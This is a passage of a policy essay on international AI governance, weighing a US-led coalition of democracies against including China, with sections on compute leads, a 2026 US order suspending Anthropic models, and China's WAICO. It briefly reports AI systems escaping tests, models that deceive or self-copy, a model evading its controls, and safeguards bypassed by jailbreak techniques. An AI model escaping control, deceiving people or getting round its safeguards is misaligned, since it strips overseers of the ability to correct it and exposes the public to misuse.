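One objection is that this danger falls mainly on people inside the country. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, in the left-wing American magazine *Current Affairs*, criticises Amodei for dividing the world into democracies and autocracies. On this view, other countries should ask whether a state is aggressive, not whether it is autocratic. Amodei writes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI. But he also fears that a state with a large enough lead could dominate every other country, and he notes that China exports surveillance technology to other authoritarian governments. The objection is stronger against limiting membership to democracies than against the fear of China, because that rule would exclude a peaceful but undemocratic monarchy and admit a democracy that attacks its neighbours.

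A bigger difficulty is that a democratic lead would do little to prevent repression within China. Police don't need the world's best models, and Chinese developers are already only months behind the leaders. Amodei concedes that even if rival powers held one another in check, each could repress its own population. To prevent that, the coalition would have to deny China the compute to run models on a large scale as well as to train them, which is much harder than staying ahead.

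Democratic governments could misuse the same tools. Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI as his second concern, after the Chinese Communist Party, because systems that need few operators could bypass the usual safeguards. He would ban mass domestic surveillance and propaganda by AI, and the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. The US government has resisted such limits. LBC reported that it put Anthropic on a supply-chain blacklist after the company refused in 2026 to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's own record is mixed. It has had a US defence contract worth up to $200 million, and it works with Palantir, a data company whose software American immigration officers use to track migrants, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

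The second premise therefore gives good reason to fear Chinese dominance, but less reason to trust a coalition merely because its members hold elections. Much would depend on whether Amodei's safeguards applied to the most powerful member, whose democratic institutions V-Dem says are already weakening.

### How long a lead could last

Anthropic describes two versions of 2028. In the first, the United States has tightened its controls on chips and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the gap is growing. In the second, Washington has left the loopholes open or relaxed the controls. Chinese models trail by only a few months, and Chinese companies sell cheap data centres and models across much of the developing world. Anthropic gives no probabilities and leaves out some plausible futures, such as one in which Washington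 tightens the controls and China catches up anyway.

The predicted lead comes mostly from compute. Anthropic cites an estimate that, under tighter restrictions, America would have roughly 11 times as much of it as China's AI sector. A rough calculation shows how that could turn into a lead in time. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold every two years, as in the estimates that Ho and colleagues cite, then a developer with one eleventh of the leader's compute reaches the leader's current level after

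2 × log₁₀(11) ≈ 2.1 years, or about 25 months.

If the requirement falls tenfold every year instead, the lag is about 12 or 13 months. These figures match Anthropic's range well. But they assume that Chinese developers make the same algorithmic progress at the same time, that both sides put similar shares of their compute into their best model, and that nobody takes shortcuts.

Chinese developers have bought smuggled chips, rented American ones in other countries, and used distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic says these shortcuts are why they have stayed close to American developers despite the export controls Washington has imposed since 2022. That is plausible, but it also means the forecast depends on closing loopholes that four years of controls have left open. Distillation is especially hard to stop, because an American company that sells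 its model to the public has to distinguish thousands of fraudulent accounts from ordinary customers.

Even a two-year lead might be temporary, so its value depends on what happens in the meantime. Amodei expects the lead to grow, because AI systems increasingly help build their successors and the leader has the best systems. If he is right, a short lead in 2028 could become permanent. If knowledge spreads faster than the leader improves, the coalition would only delay a capable Chinese AI and would need a plan for when it arrives.

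### What a lead would do for safety

When competitors are close behind, companies have an incentive to release models before testing them properly, and governments worry that regulation will let rivals overtake them. Anthropic argues that a comfortable lead would ease both pressures. It also argues that American developers take more care. By its count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had reported testing whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that, when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

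That is a large difference, and Anthropic cites a similar result for a newer Chinese model. But these tests measure how easily a criminal can misuse a model, not whether an American company could keep control of a much more capable one.

In *The Hopium Wars*, a reply to Amodei's 2024 essay, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology physicist Max Tegmark objected above all to the plan for "scaling quickly". He argued that developers are closer to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) than to knowing how to control it. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people. Tegmark calls the contest a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, the winner would be no better off than the loser, having created a system that neither side controls. He also argued that a Western race would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, and that both sides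 would then cut corners on safety.

A simple inequality shows where he and Amodei disagree. Let r be the extra probability of losing control of AI that racing creates, and a the amount by which racing reduces the probability of lasting authoritarian dominance. Let h be the harm of that dominance as a fraction of the harm from losing control. Racing is then worth the risk if

a × h > r.

Suppose racing adds 10 percentage points to the risk of losing control of AI and cuts the risk of authoritarian dominance by 25 points (both numbers are invented). Racing is then justified if authoritarian dominance would be at least 40 percent as bad as losing control, and many people would accept that. Tegmark would put the added risk of losing control far higher, so high that no realistic cut in the risk of authoritarian dominance could make up for it. Amodei agrees that loss of control is a serious danger,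 but he is more hopeful that developers can prevent it. The escapes from tests that alarmed governments in 2026 are some evidence for Tegmark's worry.

Supporters of the coalition can reply that a lead lets the leader slow down, but it would have to choose to do so, and it would still have competitors other than China. Niall Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled races in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), one between the superpowers and the other among a handful of companies. A two-year lead over China would leave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as close to each other as before. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, American laboratories are still releasing much more capable models in 2028.

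Amodei's June essay partly answers this. He wants independent testers to examine every model above a compute threshold for dangerous abilities and the risk of losing control, and he wants governments to be able to block a release. Coalition members would coordinate these rules. If the United States adopted them, a lead could allow time for testing. Without these rules, the companies would probably use the time to compete with each other.

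Tegmark's alternative does not need a coalition. He would let companies develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific purposes, but forbid AGI until developers could give numerical safety guarantees, as makers of jet engines do. He expects the United States and China each to adopt such standards out of self-interest, then press the rest of the world to follow. This avoids the problem of who leads, but it assumes both governments will see uncontrolled AI as the greater danger. It also requires a clear line between tools and AGI, which is becoming harder to draw as companies sell agents that work alone for hours.

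### China's aims and the danger of provoking it

The case for racing also depends on what China is trying to do. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American companies have misread China's aims. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI plan, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. Beijing's March 2026 five-year plan promises only to explore ways of developing general AI. The government has not gathered the country's compute into one project, as a serious national attempt to build AGI would require. Transformer also cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an AGI "Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that Altman was using the claim as a sales pitch.

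If this reading is right, racing prevents much less, and a might be 5 percentage points instead of 25. With r still at 10, authoritarian dominance would have to be more than twice as bad as losing control of AI for racing to make sense.

There is also evidence against this criticism. Xi Jinping told the party leadership in April 2025 to "firmly seize the initiative in AI", as Chhabra noted, and the heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. Government plans can also change quickly once a technology proves useful. Anthropic's less favourable scenario requires only that Chinese models be close to the frontier and that the government put them to use quickly, even without a plan to build AGI. The criticism therefore weakens the claim that China is already racing for dominance more than the claim that China would use a lead if it got one.

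American policy may also make the first claim come true. In the summer of 2025, the White House published a plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks, an American researcher who was at a conference in Shanghai at the time, told Transformer that a Chinese participant there said the plan made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. This is a single anecdote, but it describes a real problem, since a coalition that hopes to change Chinese policy needs allies inside China.

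The worst response to a coalition would be an attack. Schmidt, who helped write the moderate coalition proposal, also wrote a paper with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang on "mutual assured AI malfunction" (covered in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War*). They argue that if one state seems about to gain dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage its projects with cyberattacks or strikes on its data centres. On that view, a coalition becomes a more likely target as its lead approaches the decisive advantage that Amodei described in 2024.

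Anthropic expects a large lead to improve the chances of an agreement with China, because Beijing would have more to gain from access to American technology and less hope of winning without it. But a weaker state may refuse any rule that would keep it weaker, and a stronger one may see no need for concessions. The early nuclear age does not support Anthropic's view. The United States was the only country with the bomb until 1949 but reached no agreement with Moscow in that time. Zelikow and colleagues note that the first agreement took eighteen years and came only after the height of the confrontation. A small lead does not prevent talks either, since Washington and Beijing were considering official discussions on AI in spring 2026.

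How the coalition uses its strength may matter as much as how strong it is. *Coercive Cooperation* distinguishes threats, which announce a punishment, from warnings, which describe dangers that follow from the situation. It suggests that warnings may be more believable and less provocative. Amodei's 2024 plan to isolate the coalition's "worst adversaries" until they give up is much closer to a threat.

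### Whether other countries would join

Amodei hopes to make membership so valuable that countries will adopt the coalition's standards to join. Besides chips, he would offer members help against cyberattacks and joint approval of new medicines, so that a drug that AI helps to discover could reach patients in many countries sooner. Anthropic expects success to bring more success, because a larger lead makes the United States a more attractive partner, and more partners mean a bigger market and more influence over the rules.

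Rich allies have obvious reasons to accept, because most already buy American models and rely on American protection. Many other countries could use Chinese models instead. In Anthropic's own pessimistic scenario, Chinese companies win poorer markets with models that are slightly worse but much cheaper, and that customers can run on their own machines. No foreign government can switch off a model once a customer has downloaded it. To compete, the coalition would have to subsidise access on a large scale, and Amodei does not say who would pay.

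Kenya or Indonesia might agree to safety tests in return for chips, but the standard on repression would probably keep China out. The coalition could therefore grow to include most of the world and still exclude the only other country that can build frontier AI.

### Whether democracies keep agreements better

Political scientists have found some evidence that democracies keep their promises better than other states do, which would make a coalition of democracies more useful. Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic States and Commitment in International Relations*, found that military alliances between democracies lasted longer than those that included non-democracies. He attributed this partly to stable public preferences and orderly changes of leadership, and partly to the way democracies build foreign commitments into their own laws and institutions.

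*Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation* (Leeds, 1999) found that pairs of democracies cooperated more than other pairs of states. Partners have more reason to believe a democratic leader's promises because voters can punish the leader for a failed foreign policy and institutions make it harder to change course. Mixed pairs of one democracy and one autocracy cooperated less than pairs of autocracies, which is discouraging for an agreement between Washington and Beijing. But the data come from the Cold War, when many mixed pairs were on opposite sides of a conflict that had causes besides regime type.

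*Autocracies and International Cooperation* (Mattes and Rodríguez, 2014) found that single-party states cooperate more than states under military or personal rule. A ruling party can hold its leader somewhat accountable, and it limits sudden policy changes. That would make China a better partner than most autocracies. But the data end in 2004, and Xi has since concentrated power in his own hands and removed presidential term limits.

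Other research has found democracies less reliable. In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004), Gartzke and Gleditsch found that democracies were less likely to come to an ally's aid in war, and argued that changes of government and public opinion make it harder to honour old promises. The United States, for example, left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, after a change of president. All these averages have a selection problem, since governments mostly sign agreements they already intend to keep. None of the four studies covered rules that would cost a country's most valuable companies money, as AI safety rules would.

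According to the research, democracies are modestly better partners on average. But an AI coalition would depend much more on one member than on the average, and in June 2026 allies saw how that member might behave.

### Évian and the June suspension

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's most capable models at the time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including the company's employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

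The government's letter gave no details. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to get around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with certain hacking tasks. The company said the technique had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It called the order a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments", according to *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026). The government may have known more than it disclosed, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down.

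The order's scope mattered more to allies than the reason for it. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, yet the order treated British citizens the same as Chinese citizens. In a post that ended with "America First. Always.", Pentagon official Kirsten Davies defended the decision as a matter of security for Americans and allies.

Five days later, with both models still offline, President Trump and the other G7 leaders had lunch with about a dozen technology executives at Évian-les-Bains in France. The private meeting produced no commitments, and most of what is known about it comes from anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American-led coalition to shape the rules for AI. Amodei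 proposed that its members share access to frontier models and trade in chips without China, and that they work together against cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, agreed that the United States could lead. Altman instead asked for an international forum to set testing standards and provide impartial analysis.

The suspension was brief, and Anthropic has since released newer versions of both models. But Amodei's plan would not have prevented the suspension. He wants each member to keep "full authority over its own affairs", which includes Washington's authority over exports. A hospital in Toronto or a bank in Paris that relied on the best American model could still lose it without warning or appeal. Allies could ask for notice before any suspension, exemptions for approved users, or a joint decision on when a model is too dangerous to share. They have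 some bargaining power because the chip supply chain runs through their countries too. Such an agreement would limit the United States as well as China, and neither the Biden administration's chip rule nor the June order suggests that Washington is ready to accept such limits.

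## The case for including China

On 13 June 2026, the day after Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, Jordan Ryan, a former United Nations official, published *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a reply to Amodei's June essay. Ryan welcomed the idea that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but he objected that Amodei keeps comparing AI to nuclear weapons without discussing how governments dealt with them. The non-proliferation treaty and International Atomic Energy Agency inspections covered rivals as well as friends.

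Ryan and others who want a wider regime make five main claims. The worst dangers of AI would harm members and outsiders alike. A capable outsider can undercut the members' rules. Inspectors can see only the places they are allowed to enter. Governments are more likely to follow rules they helped write. And states left outside will build rival bodies, as China may have done in Shanghai in July 2026.

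### Dangers that cross borders

An engineered virus would infect people regardless of their governments' alliances. Ryan adds that many poor countries are especially exposed, because their hospitals have little spare capacity and their infrastructure is poorly defended against cyberattack. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which China and the United States both called many AI risks "inherently international in nature".

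The shared danger is a reason to include China only if China can also build dangerous models, or soon will. If only American companies could build a model that designs viruses, American law could protect everyone, and China would benefit without signing an agreement.

Shared danger still matters because it gives Beijing its own reason to keep an agreement. That reason is stronger for dangers that no government can aim at an enemy without risking harm to itself, such as a pandemic or an AI system that has escaped human control. It is weaker for cyberattacks, which governments can aim and which both countries employ people to carry out. Ryan treats biological and cyber risks together, but an agreement on pandemics or loss of control looks much easier to reach than one on hacking.

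Some Chinese experts do share the worry. Wasil and Durgin found a paper by Peking University computer scientists who expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, to end in catastrophe by default. A Chinese standards committee told companies to be careful with models that can deceive people or copy themselves. But Wasil and Durgin searched only for statements that acknowledged such risks, so we can't tell from their collection how common the worry is or whether it influences China's leaders.

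### Undercutting the members' rules

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel estimates the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. China's share is just under the 17 percent at which the strict club in the earlier worked example loses its advantage if exclusion doubles the risk from outsiders.

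China's influence on safety is probably larger than its share of compute, because its companies give their models away. In July 2026, China's Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) placed it third on one index of model performance, behind two of Anthropic's models, and put total downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models at nearly a billion. Even if a coalition of democracies made every American company test whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, a criminal in Toronto could still download a Chinese model that nobody had tested.

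In *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, an essay for the research centre GovAI, Adan gives a similar example. Specialised AI tools for designing biological molecules need little compute, so many countries may already be able to build harmful ones. If one country let companies publish these tools, it could endanger all the others.

If members agreed not to release the weights of any model that failed a biological test, China's promise would be valuable and fairly easy to check. Admitting China would not stop a Chinese company from breaking the rules, and the other members might be slower to suspect a partner than a rival, but outsiders could download a suspicious model after its release and test it themselves.

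Beijing might also restrict open models for its own reasons. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' models. This restriction would remove much of the problem without any agreement, though Chinese companies could still sell online access to the models.

### Letting inspectors in

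Ryan argues that a governance regime has to monitor AI wherever the risks are, but a coalition can monitor it only in friendly countries. Outsiders can learn a good deal about published models without permission, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation did when it tested DeepSeek's. But they need access to a laboratory to learn which models it keeps for its own use and how well it guards them against theft.

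Joining a treaty does not by itself open a country's facilities to inspection. China and the United States both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Ryan recalls that its members worked for a decade on a system for checking compliance, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft and withdrew from the negotiations. He concludes that governments should start designing inspections for AI early. A less hopeful conclusion is that governments refuse inspections that might expose commercial and military secrets, and AI laboratories have many of both. The US rejection also weakens the assumption that China would be the one to refuse.

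### Helping to write the rules

Ryan thinks that states will not cooperate fully with a system that rich countries design and then present to everyone else. Adan makes the same argument about poorer countries in general. If they join the talks early, they are more likely to stay committed, and they can object to a feature before it is too late to change it.

Her historical evidence is weak. She suggests that two agreements led by rich countries, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, faltered because they left out most of the world. But France pulled out of the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament voted down the anti-counterfeiting agreement in 2012. Opposition within rich countries did at least as much damage as resentment from the countries left out.

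Adan also mentions two counterexamples. Many countries copied the European Union's data protection law, which they had no part in writing, and more than 130 joined a minimum corporate tax plan that began in the OECD and the G20. Access to European customers and the prospect of tax revenue probably mattered more to them than helping to write the rules. Macron's plan to make market access conditional on the Paris Call uses the same kind of incentive.

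Letting more governments help write the rules also changes what the rules cover. Before the first UN dialogue on AI, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. If every government helps write the rules, governments may be more loyal to them, but the rules may do less about frontier AI.

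The argument is also stronger for Kenya than for China, because a coalition could consult Kenya and still exclude China. Unlike Kenya, China is too powerful for any coalition to force it to adopt safety rules, so it will follow only those it chooses to accept.

### The organisation in Shanghai

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the best test of whether exclusion produces rivals. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, with Guterres in attendance. Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37, counting Russia as part of Asia:

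| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
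| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

In November, Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* put the number of signatories at 38.

According to SESEC's summary of the founding agreement, a Council makes decisions, a Secretariat carries them out, and any state may join. The organisation will train people, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the UN's work on AI, although Caixin Global (2026) noted that it operates outside the UN system. In June, Guey and colleagues gave the plan one point out of five for institutional machinery. It would now earn at least three because it has a charter, a secretariat and a defined membership.

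That month, before any state had announced that it would join, Guey and colleagues also predicted that the members would be mainly developing countries that are largely absent from Western-led bodies. They expected no political or values test for entry and little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI.

The membership fits the prediction about developing countries well. By SESEC's count, 34 of the 37 member states are in Asia, Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean. None of the OECD's 38 members has joined, whereas about seven of China's 36 partners would belong to the OECD if they had been chosen at random from UN members. The prediction about entry also came true, but it was a safe one because China had been advertising open membership for a year.

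The evidence on overlap is less impressive. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership, and the Partnership has invited Malaysia. Even a random selection of countries would produce only about five shared members, based on an older list of the Partnership's members that has only 28 countries. The Partnership has since grown to 46 countries, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, and some of the newer members may also have joined WAICO.

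All three predictions therefore came true, or nearly so, but they concern who would join WAICO, not why China built it. Guey and colleagues describe it as a case of dissatisfied states creating an institution to contest the existing ones. This supports the case for inclusion only if exclusion made China dissatisfied, and the dates are ambiguous. The Global Partnership had met without China since 2020, and the safety institutes formed their network without it in November 2024. But China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative, the forerunner of WAICO, two weeks before it took part in the Bletchley summit. It proposed WAICO in July 2025, five months after signing the Paris summit's statement. Beijing has wanted to write international rules for AI for years, and would probably have built a similar organisation even if it had been included.

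Exclusion probably mattered more to the other members. Ethiopia, Laos and Zambia had no seat in the G7, the Global Partnership or the institutes' network. China offered them one in the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), and has also promised about 5,000 training places through its regional partnerships. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* cites a Chinese research institute that contrasts WAICO's openness with American export controls and closed groupings. Exclusion helps China recruit members, even if it did not lead to WAICO's creation.

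Basu wrote in *China's Pivot on Global AI* (May 2026) that developing countries had not backed Beijing's new institutions, but more than two dozen did so eight weeks later. His broader observation, that these governments want to deal with every major power and avoid choosing between them, has held up better. Kazakhstan joined the American-led Pax Silica three weeks before becoming a founding member of WAICO, and it also signed the September call for mandatory testing. Georgia signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024 (Verdragenbank, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) and WAICO's agreement in 2026.

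WAICO's published priorities are training, trade and support for the UN, so it is not yet a rival source of safety rules. It may have a greater effect in the UN General Assembly, where its 38 signatories have almost a fifth of the votes. Basu expects China to use the organisation to settle common positions before debates there. If so, a safety institution that needed the Assembly's approval would have to win over many of these countries.

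### Surveillance and the Bletchley invitation

In September 2023, while Britain was deciding whom to invite to the first global summit on AI safety, Columbia law professor Anu Bradford wrote in the Taipei Times that rules made without China would have only a limited effect. But she added that if China attended, the summit could no longer discuss how governments use AI to watch their own citizens, or any other issue that divides democracies from autocracies.

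Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit, and a Chinese vice-minister attended. The resulting Bletchley Declaration is consistent with Bradford's forecast on surveillance. It mentions human rights and privacy in general terms, but not democracy or state surveillance. It is hard to say how much China influenced this wording, because Britain had already published summit objectives focused on the most advanced models before it confirmed China's invitation.

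China's presence did not weaken the language on safety. The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration warned that deliberate misuse or loss of control of frontier systems posed substantial risks and could cause catastrophic harm. Britain also held some of the talks without China. On the second day, a smaller group of governments met the leading companies and agreed to cooperate on testing models before release.

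The later summits make a rough comparison possible:

| Summit | Did China sign? | Did the United States sign? | Main subject of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Dangers of frontier AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 | No | Yes | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | Yes | No | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Access to AI and its benefits |

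At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the European Union adopted a leaders' declaration that includes a commitment to democratic values. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed a separate ministerial statement. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign. In New Delhi, more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration that relied on voluntary initiatives.

This supports Bradford on one point, since China signed neither text at the summit whose leaders endorsed democratic values. It does not support the fear that China would weaken the summits' concern with safety. That concern faded most at Paris and New Delhi, after the American government had changed its mind. Basu notes that at Paris, Vice President JD Vance treated safety worries as a hindrance to winning the AI race. A year later in New Delhi, the American delegation promoted American chips and models.

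Leaving surveillance out of talks with China does less harm because democracies can address it elsewhere. The Council of Europe has a convention on AI and human rights, and the EU's AI Act restricts facial recognition. Neither helps people in Xinjiang, but a summit without China would not have helped them either.

### Secrets, delay and respectability

Joint safety work could teach a rival things it should not know. Two teams that compare how they got a model to help with a pathogen come close to exchanging instructions for doing it. Techniques that make a model more reliable also make it more useful, including to an army. These risks are a good reason to keep the most sensitive testing among close allies, as Zelikow and colleagues suggest. But they give little reason to withhold a warning from China that a certain kind of model has started evading its controls.

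Talks could also help whoever is behind catch up. Suppose American models are eight months ahead, and American companies pause development for six months while diplomats negotiate. The lead shrinks to two months if Chinese developers keep working, but stays the same if they pause too. The United States could avoid losing its lead by refusing to slow down until China agrees to do so too, although both sides would then keep taking risks during the negotiations.

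The objection about legitimacy is harder to answer. Basu argues that China treats AI governance as a way to entrench state control and wants international bodies to endorse this approach. He expects AI models from Chinese companies to censor ideas such as the right to protest wherever customers use them. A seat in a respected safety body could help Beijing present such control as ordinary good practice.

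Chinese rules show how that could happen. The standards committee's 2024 document on generative AI security, which warned about models deceiving people and copying themselves, also covers political speech. According to Wasil and Durgin, the main security risks it lists include content that harms the nation's image or encourages people to overthrow the socialist system. Companies must suspend a user who enters "illegal" or "unhealthy" requests three times in a row, or five times in a day. If an international agreement simply required members to make AI "safe", China could claim that its censorship was a way of complying. That claim would be much harder to defend if the agreement named specific dangers, such as help with making pathogens.

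China would still have respectable platforms if it were kept out of a safety body. It sponsored a resolution linking AI to development and national sovereignty, which the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus in 2024. China and Zambia also lead a UN group on building AI capacity that has about 80 members.

### China's positions and its own rules

China's public position has changed little since it published the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The initiative supported tests that vary with the level of risk, an international AI institution within the UN framework, and equal access to AI for all countries. China's July 2025 action plan called the UN the main channel for AI governance. When Xi announced WAICO a year later, he called for laws, monitoring and emergency plans to keep AI under human control. Chatham House observes that, in practice, human control means control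 by Communist Party bodies.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) gives a fuller version of the Chinese view. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the project, and contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and several other Chinese companies. They want a UN-centred system to prevent major global risks, including the loss of human control. They also criticize export controls as zero-sum thinking, which suggests Beijing would ask for chip access in return for joining a strict regime.

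China did not sign the September 2026 call, although the call's proposals for testing and a new institution were close to what China had said it wanted in 2023. It may not have wanted to sign a text that European leaders wrote, or it may support such an institution only while there is little prospect of creating one.

China has more binding domestic rules for AI than the United States. Measures from 2023 make companies assess the security of some generative AI services before offering them to the public, and newer ones require labels on AI-generated content. The American executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release and rules out any licensing requirement, according to Tanner and colleagues. However, the Chinese rules mostly cover what the public sees. The 2023 measures do not apply to models that a company only researches or uses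 internally, and an AI system could escape control without reaching the public.

China can also enforce its rules quickly. Bradford points to the crackdown that began in 2020, in which technology companies gave in without the long court battles that European and American regulators face. If Beijing agreed to a safety standard, it could probably impose it on Chinese laboratories within months. But it could drop the standard just as quickly, and foreigners could not rely on Chinese courts or newspapers to reveal that it had.

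### Practice in Chinese laboratories

Figures published by Anthropic and the US government suggest that most Chinese developers do less on safety than the leading American ones. Both have an interest in that conclusion, but Chinese developers also have a weak record on voluntary commitments. Zhipu was the only mainland Chinese company among the 16 developers that made safety commitments at the Seoul summit. They promised to publish their plans for handling severe risks by the Paris summit in February 2025, and Zhipu missed the deadline.

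Chinese organisations have since taken some steps on AI safety. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments of their own through an industry alliance. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, with thresholds that developers should not cross. Wasil and Durgin noted in 2024 that China had no AI safety institute (AISI). By late 2025, a Beijing institute that calls itself an AISI was helping to write the World Internet Conference report. This partly meets the condition Zelikow and colleagues set for admitting China to a group of compute suppliers, but the Cyberspace Administration holds the power to approve public AI services.

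China's weak safety practices make it a less reliable partner, but they also mean that an international regime could achieve more by improving them. If Chinese laboratories already tested as carefully as the best American ones, leaving them out would do much less harm.

### Treaties and hotlines

China came late to arms control and then joined most of the main treaties. It acceded to the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984 and to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 1992, almost three decades after its first nuclear test. According to American officials, it had helped Pakistan build a nuclear bomb in the 1980s. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has admitted that treaty's inspectors. Like the United States, it has signed but not ratified the treaty banning nuclear tests.

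In 2020 China refused to join American and Russian talks on limiting nuclear arsenals because its own was much smaller. A freeze would have left China permanently behind, whereas the chemical weapons treaty imposes the same ban on every member. Beijing would probably make the same distinction in AI. It might accept a safety test that applied equally to every laboratory, but would almost certainly reject a limit that preserved the American lead.

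China has been more reluctant about measures for handling a crisis. ChinaTalk's *Seeing Xi + APEC Readout Deep Read* quotes Michèle Flournoy, who ran Pentagon policy early in the Obama administration. She proposed hotlines and an agreement on incidents at sea, like those the United States had with the Soviet Union, but her Chinese counterparts refused. They said that since the Americans seemed to want these measures so much, they should offer something in return, such as dropping the subject of Taiwan. They also said such protections would encourage the United States to take more risks. Flournoy said that when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, days passed before anyone in Beijing answered the phone.

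The worry about encouraging risk would apply to AI too. A government that is behind in the AI race might see an accident-reporting system as a safety net that lets the leader go faster.

Flournoy left the Pentagon in 2012, and her account is incomplete. In 2014 China and the United States agreed on rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, and on advance notice of major military activities. The greater problem since then has been keeping channels open. China cut off several military contacts in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and restored them only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. An arrangement for sharing warnings about AI could break down in the same way, when both governments needed it.

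## Cold War arms control between ideological enemies

The United States and the Soviet Union each saw the other's political system as a threat to its own survival, yet they reached more than a dozen arms control agreements between 1963 and 1991. None of these agreements restricted membership by political system. Supporters of including China in AI governance often cite this record. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) draw the opposite lesson, arguing that states cheat when their security is at stake and that AI safety agreements will never bind illiberal countries.

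There are examples to support both readings:

| Agreement | Year | Notable states outside at first | How members could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | 1946 | Never adopted | International management of dangerous plants, plus inspections |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | China, France | Air sampling, seismographs and satellites |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan | Inspections of civilian nuclear sites in non-nuclear states |
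| Two agreements on missiles and missile defences | 1972 | Only the two superpowers took part | Satellites |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | China, France | No inspections |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Open at first to seven supplier states | Members' own export licensing and intelligence |
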